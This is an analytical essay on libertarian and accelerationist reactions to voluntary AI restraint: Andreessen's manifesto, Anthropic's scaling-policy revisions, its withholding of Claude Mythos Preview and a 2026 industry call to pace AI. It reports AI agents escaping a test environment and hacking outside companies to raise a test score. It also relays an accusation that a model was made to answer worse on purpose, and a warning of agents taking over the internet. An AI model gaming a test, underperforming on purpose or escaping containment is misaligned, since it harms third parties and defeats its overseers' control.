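Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) endorses accelerationism by name and puts Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can last as a source because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited. He also argues that intelligence produces technology and that AI will multiply intelligence.

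He also writes that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire." He believes "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder."

"Any deceleration" covers a company's decision as well as a government's. But his next sentence refers to AI that "was prevented from existing", which sounds more like outsiders stopping a developer. Someone could therefore read the passage as an attack on government bans alone.

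His list of enemies makes that reading hard to maintain. It includes "deceleration" itself, and Andreessen also describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology under such names as "existential risk", "social responsibility", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Several of these are largely company practices. Trust and safety is online platforms' work against fraud, harassment and other abuse. Tech ethics often means codes of conduct and internal reviews. Risk management is a normal function of any large firm, and it includes scaling policies, the first of which Anthropic had published only a month earlier, though Andreessen doesn't mention it. Someone who objected only to state compulsion would have no reason to list these practices as enemies.

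### What a 90-day wait costs

Suppose a finished model would prevent 1,000 deaths a day and its developer holds it back for 90 days. By Andreessen's reasoning, the wait causes 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 deaths. The total is the same no matter who decided to wait, so by the source test this is an objection to restraint.

Even if the model would take years to produce new treatments, a 90-day delay moves the whole schedule back by 90 days, and the eventual loss is still the number of lives the treatments would save in 90 days at the full rate. This is true only if the model's release determines when the treatments arrive. If clinical trials or hospital budgets limit the pace, some or all of the delay may cause no loss of life.

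Who decides to delay can still affect the number of deaths. When one firm waits, patients may be able to use a rival's model, so the delay could cause far fewer than 90,000 deaths. When a law makes every firm wait, patients have no substitute. The lives argument is therefore usually stronger against an industry-wide delay than against one cautious company. This difference comes from competition rather than coercion. If a firm far ahead of its rivals chose to wait, as many people could die as under a legal delay, and the same is true if several firms freely agreed to wait together.

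Andreessen leaves out the deaths that a developer might cause by releasing a model too early. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". To include these deaths, let D be the number of people who would die if the release went badly wrong, and r the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of that. Waiting saves lives on balance when r × D is greater than the 90,000 lives lost to the delay.

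| Deaths if the release goes wrong | How much the wait must lower the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| 8 billion | about 0.001 percentage points |

A delay must be very effective to be worth it if the worst outcome is a million deaths, but a tiny improvement is enough to justify it if the worst outcome is human extinction, even before counting future generations.

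Accelerationists have reasonable replies. The wait lowers the probability only if the developer uses the time to do something useful, such as repair a safeguard, so they can ask what the 90 days are for. They can also object that a minute chance of extinction would justify almost any delay, and then another after it. And AI might prevent other catastrophes, which is a further reason not to wait. Verdon's example is an asteroid that an advanced civilisation could deflect but a stagnant one could not. All of these replies concern how large the risks and benefits of waiting are, though. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will lead to deaths may be true if he is counting only the people who die waiting, but we can't tell from it whether more people would live or die overall.

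Meyer also doubts that anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Safety advocates could exempt specialised medical systems from a delay, but that wouldn't fully answer Andreessen. A general-purpose model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone make a poison, and a developer that holds back the whole model also delays the drugs it could help design.

Calling delay "murder" is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports. A firm that withholds a useful product fails to save people rather than killing them, and libertarians in particular usually deny that anyone may force a stranger to rescue someone. If delay were murder, even Nozick's minimal state could order a company to release its model. Andreessen doesn't propose this, and it would fit badly with the rest of his essay, so he probably doesn't mean the word literally.

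### The libertarian strand

Much of the manifesto is about freedom from the state. Andreessen invokes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He borrows David Friedman's idea that people do things for others out of love, for money or because they are forced to, and writes that "the force experiment has been run and found wanting." He lists statism and central planning among his enemies. His main example of harmful caution is nuclear power, which he says bad ideas "effectively outlawed". He says his enemies are ideas, not people, and proposes to win over those who hold them by explaining why their fears are unwarranted.

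This strand gives him a reason to leave cautious companies alone. He wants decisions to rest with "the people with actual information", and a developer usually knows more about its own unreleased model than an outside investor does. Jezos and Bayeslord have a similar reason. They imagine many small "network states" with different rules competing for members, and one could presumably choose to move slowly.

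Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* gives another reason not to read the list of enemies too simply. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has a written code of ethics, and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. The code is weak evidence, since a16z is a registered investment adviser and American law requires such advisers to have one. His seat at Meta is somewhat better evidence that he can tolerate ordinary safety work, though a director doesn't necessarily approve of every department.

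The same article suggests that Andreessen put his enemies in quotation marks to signal that they are good ideas taken too far. This is plausible, but his complaint still isn't specifically about government. Axios reports that he blames both the public and private sectors for the excess, and describes him as averse to regulation "whether official or informal". On this charitable reading, Andreessen could accept a firm that screens for fraud and still condemn one that shelves a finished model for months.

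The two strands are compatible, and Andreessen probably holds both objections, although he never discusses a developer that chooses to wait.

### How "slowing AI" became "regulation"

Some press coverage in October 2023 obscured the objection to restraint. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* put "regulation" in its headline where Andreessen had written about deceleration. His essay mentions regulation only once, in the phrase "regulatory capture". The article itself was more accurate, quoting the sentence in full and saying he objected to impeding AI "in any way". But it also called the essay "a mostly tame, libertarian argument" and gave regulation as the main thing he opposed. Meyer likewise called the essay a defence of "libertarian capitalism".

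Other outlets kept the original meaning. Business Insider's headline was *Slowing down on AI will cause preventable deaths* (2023), and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) referred to "any pause on AI development". Axios also reported that Andreessen would speak at a Senate forum on AI the following week. Legislators were already debating new rules, so a journalist could easily assume that anyone who attacked caution was attacking regulation.

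The substitution matters because a reader who saw only 404 Media's headline would expect Andreessen to accept voluntary safeguards. A safety advocate might offer him a scaling policy as a compromise that requires no law. That would satisfy Thierer, but Andreessen had just named risk management as an enemy.

### Whether the position has softened

Andreessen shows little sign of softening his position. On January 1, 2026, his firm reposted a conversation about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) and described the essay as his vision for the future of technology. The repost adds no new argument, but it suggests that the firm still stands by the manifesto.

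Andreessen's politics are not much more informative. In 2024 he and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Donald Trump, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's AI policies. Either objection could have led them to do so. Masnick (2026) argued in June that Trump was by then shutting down AI, and that the two investors had wanted access to power all along. The claim about their motives is a critic's guess, and it doesn't establish what Andreessen thinks about a company that slows down voluntarily.

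The libertarian magazine Reason interviewed Verdon about AI safety and decentralisation in December 2024. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his online persona as saying that accelerationists are building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Longview's November 2025 podcast episode *The Accelerationists*, which features Verdon, describes a movement that believes faster AI is "morally necessary". In April 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who favours a more careful acceleration that guards against concentrated power and loss of control. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* still defined Verdon's side as pushing progress as quickly as possible.

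He was more moderate about government in his Manifold interview that summer. He said that he had once wanted no centralisation at all but now thought some balance was important. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, but he thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and that no regulation was best for now. This was a small concession on state compulsion, and he conceded much less on restraint.

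When an interviewer asked about a global pause, Verdon answered that the United States and China would secretly carry on even under a deal, because there is "too much upside". He was delighted that some people, after reading him, had started companies instead of joining an AI safety lab. He also criticised several of Anthropic's decisions. He accused the company of making one of its models quietly give worse answers about machine learning, and said it would build something different if it cared about what the market wants. No government had ordered Anthropic to do these things, so his complaints go beyond an objection to coercion. Verdon wants speed, but he worries at least as much about one company controlling a far more powerful AI than anyone else has, which is partly why he supports open-source models.

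Verdon's argument about "hyperstition", the idea that beliefs can bring about what they predict, applies even more directly to voluntary safety work. He thinks people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely, much as researchers who study dangerous viruses might let one escape. If he is right, a company shouldn't spend much time looking for ways its models could do harm, whether or not a law requires it. The virus comparison has some force for research that creates a new danger, but much less for a company testing an existing model, because attackers will look for the same weaknesses anyway.

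It is hard to know how much of this Verdon believes. He told Manifold that he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" who took the extreme opposite of the prevailing view to balance it, and that one purpose was to stop governments from over-regulating AI. His early attacks on caution may therefore overstate his opposition to restraint. His opposition to coercion also has limits. He called governments the last people he wanted in charge of AI, but he put most of the blame on Anthropic for its dispute with the Trump administration over the company's newest models.

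## Anthropic's scaling policy: restraint with no law behind it

Anthropic has twice given critics of coercion and of restraint an example of a company voluntarily holding back. In 2023 it published general rules about when it must wait, and in April 2026 it withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, though those rules didn't require it to.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

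The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it made a catastrophic attack substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive on its own.

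A company can cause harm by releasing a dangerous model or by simply possessing one, since somebody might steal it. Anthropic therefore attached two sets of safeguards to ASL-3. Before training an ASL-3 model, it had to have security that would probably keep criminals from stealing it. Before releasing the model, it had to guard against misuse and have experts attack the safeguards until they found no remaining risk of catastrophe.

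Under its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic would pause training, delay release or both if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as something Anthropic was "unilaterally adopting" and singles out the pause as perhaps its most notable feature. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that other developers' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

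Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce any of this. Currently, a designated staff member oversees the policy, employees can report breaches anonymously, and the board must approve changes. Some laws, covered in a later section, now require developers to publish similar frameworks, but Anthropic deals with those requirements in separate documents.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the earlier revisions, and the company's website lists the later ones.

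| Version | Main changes | Promise to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | First version | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Treats dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger as separate lists; tests every six months instead of three | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-funded state build weapons; drops the promise to define each level's tests in advance | Unchanged |
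| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Unchanged |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | As in 3.0, but states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |

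The 2025 revisions made some safeguards easier to meet but kept the promise itself. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic gave most of it up.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to do the same.

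Anthropic also concluded that some of the later safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

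Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first, described in the opening section, is when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with few resources, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily wait.

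Anthropic still thinks restraint would be good if everyone practised it, so the rewrite doesn't place it among the critics of restraint.

The 2023 promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. But the post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

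The clearest complaints about the rewrite came from people who wanted more restraint. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. His complaint is about whether Anthropic can be trusted to keep its word. Critics of coercion have no particular reason to care how strict a company's private rules are, and critics of restraint should have been pleased to see them loosened. But no prominent libertarian or accelerationist appears to have commented on the rewrite, so we don't know what any of them thought of it.

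### The model that Anthropic kept back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model for a few weeks to find thousands of security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

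The same skill would help attackers, so Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It said it wanted to offer such models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

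Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the scaling policy's requirements. None of the four thresholds in the policy's February rewrite concerns hacking, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover were still low. Mythos is therefore not evidence that scaling policies work, or that they deprive people of useful models. It is still a good example of voluntary restraint, and perhaps a better one than the policy, because Anthropic gave up sales without having promised to.

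A Just Security essay arguing for more legal oversight observed that no regulator could have demanded the limits. It also said that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely, but that looks less certain after what happened in June.

Anthropic alone decided the limits for only about three weeks. In late April the White House opposed a plan to give 120 companies access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. After that, a company without access couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic or the government was keeping it out. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), after several weeks of work with existing partners, the US government and others.

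A week later, Anthropic released a version to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as having safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive questions about biology, while a less restricted model, Mythos 5, stayed with selected users. Ordinary customers had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended access for everybody and that the department lifted its order less than three weeks after issuing it.

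This sequence is close to a natural source test. In April a company chose to limit a powerful model, and in June the state ordered limits on two closely related ones. The match is imperfect because the June order followed reports that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it cut off a product people were already using.

### What libertarians said

Critics complained that Anthropic's warnings were insincere, that its restraint was useless, that users were missing out, or that regulation would follow. A critic could make any one of these complaints without thinking restraint is wrong.

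The most direct libertarian attack on the April limits is *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, published on Mises Wire, a site run by the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics. The article calls the announcement "a major marketing coup" and argues that Anthropic portrayed AI as dangerous, and itself as uniquely responsible, to invite government favours. It accepts that Anthropic's leaders may be sincere about the danger. It does not argue that Anthropic should have released the model or that the delay harmed anyone.

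The article's phrase "horribly-authoritarian policies" refers to laws that Anthropic has supported, not to its decision about whom to sell to, though a reader who saw the phrase quoted alone could easily misunderstand it. The article therefore objects to coercion before it has happened, because without the prospect of those laws its complaint would only be about advertising, which coerces nobody.

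The fear that voluntary restraint will lead to legislation is reasonable. Anthropic has written that it hoped its scaling policy would become a voluntary standard or inform legislation. Will Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, argued that the model changed the terms of the policy debate, and contrasted what followed with the Trump administration's earlier enthusiasm for innovation. But a voluntary act is not wrong just because it helps to bring about a law. A firm's honest account of an accident can also lead to a law, and the firm should not be blamed for publishing it.

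Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, told Anthropic to drop its "regulate-us-please political advocacy" and concentrate on competing. He wants the company to stop lobbying. Competing would not require it to release models faster, since a firm can compete with a cautious product as well as with a reckless one.

Other libertarians objected only when the government intervened. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, attacked the June order in the libertarian magazine Reason. She suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and asked why the flaws were too dangerous for foreigners from allied countries but acceptable for Americans. She also doubted that Congress could write neutral rules for such a power. She mentioned that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group, but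 didn't criticise the company for that.

Brown quotes Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, who accused Anthropic of having "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" but still called the order "truly outrageous". Because Thierer dislikes the company's politics, his defense of it is better evidence of a principled objection to coercion than another attack on a safety bill would be.

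Thierer and Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, went further in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, warning that arbitrary orders "will make companies slow-walk new models, depriving the public of powerful new tools." Users would also lose those tools if a company slowed down by choice, but Chilson and Thierer were writing about delay that officials cause. Thierer also has a reason to treat voluntary delay differently, since one firm's mistaken caution leaves its rivals free to carry on. Neither man appears to have commented on the April limits.

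Some writers who distrust state regulation favour private rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), published before Mythos, presents private governance and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under relaxed rules, as a route to democracy and innovation. On that view, a company's own release limits could be part of the alternative to regulation.

### What accelerationists and their allies said

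The accelerationists have said less publicly. Marc Andreessen doesn't appear to have commented on either the scaling policy or the April limits. His manifesto attacks "risk management" in general, but that isn't a judgment about a particular model. Guillaume Verdon's criticisms of Anthropic, described in the previous section, concern other decisions.

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, criticised Anthropic twice that spring. He favours rapid development but isn't a declared member of e/acc. Small (2026) reported on April 10 that he was among critics accusing the company of regulatory capture, a complaint about its motives and the laws that might follow.

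Sacks's other criticism is closer to an objection to restraint. According to Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, around the end of April Sacks judged OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it broadly. He wrote that it might be "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use." Ball, the classical liberal who helped write the administration's AI plan, agreed with Sacks about the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic.

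Sacks was saying that Anthropic's limits had kept a useful tool from people who needed it. This complaint applies no matter who imposed the limits, because a defender without access is equally exposed. But it isn't a general objection to restraint. Sacks could believe that Anthropic misjudged this model and still think it should hold back a more dangerous one.

His reaction in June suggests as much. Brown reports that when the government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sacks defended the order as a way to keep people from a "cyber weapon". Neither objection would lead someone to criticise the company's limits but defend the government's. Sacks's positions may still be consistent, because the reported bypass could have changed his estimate of the danger.

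Sacks's comparison also supports the complaint that the restraint was useless, since a rival had released something similar within weeks. But Anthropic never claimed it could keep the capability scarce for long. It wanted to give defenders a head start, and by June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That number doesn't measure how many flaws the partners repaired before attackers found them, which matters most, but it does show that they used the head start.

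Writers outside both camps accused Anthropic of insincerity as forcefully as anyone. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the company's pattern "scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release and later released it. Several people behind that announcement went on to found Anthropic. The eventual release doesn't prove the original warning was dishonest, because a company that delays a product usually intends to sell it later. A better test is whether anything changed during the delay, and Fable 5 at least came with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked.

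None of these statements plainly says that Anthropic was wrong to hold a model back for safety reasons. The objection to restraint is hard to find in the responses to this case, although it is common in manifestos.

### Why "it is voluntary" often misses the point

To answer Sacks, a defender of Anthropic would need to show that the April limits prevented more attacks than they allowed, or that small software firms that couldn't use the model benefited anyway because Anthropic's partners repaired software that everybody uses. Pointing out that the limits were voluntary would not be enough, because that did not make these firms any better protected.

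The same answer works quite well against part of Mises Wire's objection. It shows that Anthropic had every right to choose its customers, but it doesn't address the worry that a voluntary limit will later become a licensing law. A defender could meet that worry by opposing such a law, but Anthropic can't, because it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process.

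Critics make the reverse mistake when they describe a company's own rule in the language of state power. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* praises Project Glasswing as the most robust attempt yet at self-governance by AI developers, but it also reports a widespread sense that AI companies are "usurping the powers of the state". Libertarians who share this feeling may be tempted to call the company's limits coercive, because they are used to objecting to coercion.

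### Whether a refusal to sell can be coercion

The case for calling it coercion is stronger than it looks. A small company that makes hospital software, for example, could be missing from Anthropic's list while its biggest competitors are on it. Attackers will soon have AI tools that can find flaws in the company's products, and for now Anthropic has the best tool for finding them first. The company couldn't bargain or appeal, and it would have had no say in the criteria. ProMarket described the chosen partners as "a private league of corporate titans" with exclusive access. Libertarians would object if a government agency distributed protection this way.

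Libertarians reply that nobody has a right to the product. Coercing people means, roughly, threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be, or than they have a right to be. The hospital supplier had no access to Mythos before April 7 and had none afterwards. Anthropic declined to help the supplier, which is different from threatening it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argues that a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it except on certain terms does no injustice, because the drug would not exist without the researcher and its ingredients remain available to everyone else. He contrasts the researcher with someone who takes control of the only water hole in a desert, which other people could otherwise have drunk from. Mythos resembles the drug, because Anthropic built it and other developers remained free to build their own models, as OpenAI soon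 did.

The supplier may be worse off because its competitors now have a tool it lacks, but if that counted as coercion, so would most business success. Anthropic also reported some of the flaws it found to the software's maintainers, who fixed them for everyone, including companies without access to the model.

The reply is weaker when the refusal isn't entirely private. Once the White House opposed wider access, an excluded company could fairly say that the state had helped to exclude it. It could say the same if a developer owed its dominance to licences that kept rivals out, which is the arrangement Mises Wire warns about. In either case, a libertarian should object only to the government's part in the refusal.

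Customers may also have complaints of fraud or breach of contract, which libertarians recognise. When Fable 5 first appeared, Anthropic switched users to an older model if they asked about certain risky topics. It told them about the switch unless it suspected them of distillation, which means using a powerful model's outputs to train another model. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers accused the company of misleading users, and that Anthropic apologised. A company that secretly gives customers a different product from the one they paid for deceives them, and even a minimal state protects people against fraud. A company that withdraws a service it has contracted to provide is in breach of contract. In both cases customers can claim what the company promised, but nobody can claim a model that Anthropic never offered.

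Few libertarians could also accept what follows from calling refusal coercion. They think the state may use force to stop coercion, so if Anthropic were coercing the hospital supplier, the state could order Anthropic to sell. A critic who opposes compulsion would then be justifying an order that forces the company's owners and engineers to supply a product they consider dangerous.

Someone can still object that Anthropic has too much power, since a few executives decided whose software would be protected first and the public couldn't vote them out. This is a serious complaint about accountability, but it doesn't require calling the decision coercive, and the usual remedy is more law. Just Security drew that conclusion from the April decision, arguing that people should have been protected rather than just relieved.

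## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Most earlier arguments had been about bills, which critics of coercion and critics of restraint both oppose. This time the developers themselves wanted to slow down, and the two groups of critics responded very differently.

### From the staff letter to Amodei's essay

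The calls to slow down followed an accident at OpenAI. The company disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training its models. Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

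A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for coordinating later. Someone who objects only to coercion has little reason to oppose research on such tools, though they might worry about how a government would use them.

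State legislators went further on September 4, when the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws issued a statement calling on developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). The request was for voluntary restraint, although a request from lawmakers carries some pressure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the OpenAI accident. He thought that a group of agents with more ability and no better behaviour could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

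Accelerationists often ask what developers would do with the time gained by waiting. Amodei thinks this was a good question in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. He acknowledges that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

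Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes, from a pause, which stops development and restarts it later. But Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, which lets opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't.

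### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, check its safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic does this alone, and asks governments to require it of rivals |
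| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments |

The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit inspectors, such as staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Inspection alone doesn't restrain a developer, which can still train models at full speed. In Amodei's plan, the limits on speed depend on other companies and on governments. Inspectors still matter to those limits, because no developer will trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

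Even the plan for inspectors involves coercion, because Amodei wants governments to force other frontier developers to accept them. A critic of coercion could welcome Anthropic's decision and still oppose that mandate.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay, and Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access. He made the promise within hours, before any government required it. But endorsing a slower pace for the industry did not commit any of these men to slowing down first.

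### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had criticised Anthropic in the spring, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Sacks refused to give the companies anything in return. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver, which he thought would let them form a "cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Under such a process, a company whose model had passed government review might not have to compensate people it harmed. Sacks argued that lawsuits and market pressure already discipline developers.

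Tosin Akintola made a similar argument in the libertarian magazine Reason on September 14, under a headline about how AI executives "Could Just Slow Down Themselves". Akintola's main complaints are about government. He thinks Amodei is naive to expect cooperation from authoritarian states, and he fears that American lawmakers will take far more power than the executives want to give. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow the secretary of homeland security to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Most of these complaints would disappear if the companies slowed down by choice, so by the source test Akintola objects to coercion.

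Akintola also doubts that embedded evaluators could be neutral. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Akintola points out that those supervisors answer to federal agencies, which he doesn't trust to stay out of party politics. David Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, objects to the same comparison for nearly the opposite reason. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and he fears that the evaluators wouldn't have that backing.

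Karpf (2026) holds neither the libertarian nor the accelerationist objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. He would be even less satisfied than the companies were with the answer "Go ahead."

### Whether Sacks meant it

Sacks replied with a principle, that companies may slow down as much as they like but the state should not organise it. His reply also works as a dare. Bolt (2026) read it that way in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, a title that suggests Sacks expected the companies to back down.

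Sacks gave both readings some support in an interview summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*. He said that companies should put safety first without being asked because it is their basic duty, a principle that even favours some voluntary restraint. But he also said that companies were using safety to bargain with the government, which is a charge of insincerity.

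Judging by his record, his advice was more likely a dare. In the spring he criticised the limits that Anthropic chose for Mythos, but in June he defended the government's limits on two similar models. He may still sincerely prefer lawsuits to licences, and people often use principles they believe in to embarrass an opponent. But a laboratory that took his advice and held back a useful model could not count on his approval.

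The companies' motives may be mixed too. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call to slow down may be sincere but argues that a slowdown would also help the leading laboratories strategically, by giving them time to address problems that rapid model improvement has created for them. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Neither point establishes whether slowing down is wise, because a company can profit from a good policy and a worried executive may want the money from a share sale to pay for safety research.

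### "Run faster"

Trump rejected any slowdown. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Trump said slowing down would give China a competitive advantage, and that on September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Most of Amodei's plan needs government help, which a president could have refused while still leaving the companies free to slow down. But Trump's argument about China applies equally to a voluntary slowdown.

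Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, urged companies to run as fast as possible. He was objecting to restraint, since his advice concerns a company's own decisions. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. He may not oppose every precaution, since Nvidia signed the White House's accord on auditing later that month.

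Two days after Akintola's article, Reason published a column by John Stossel that makes both objections. Stossel objects to coercion by doubting that federal regulation of the kind Amodei wants has ever worked, and to restraint by agreeing with Trump that the United States shouldn't slow AI. He also warns that innovation won't stop "if American companies do slow AI", which applies to voluntary slowdowns as well as those required by law.

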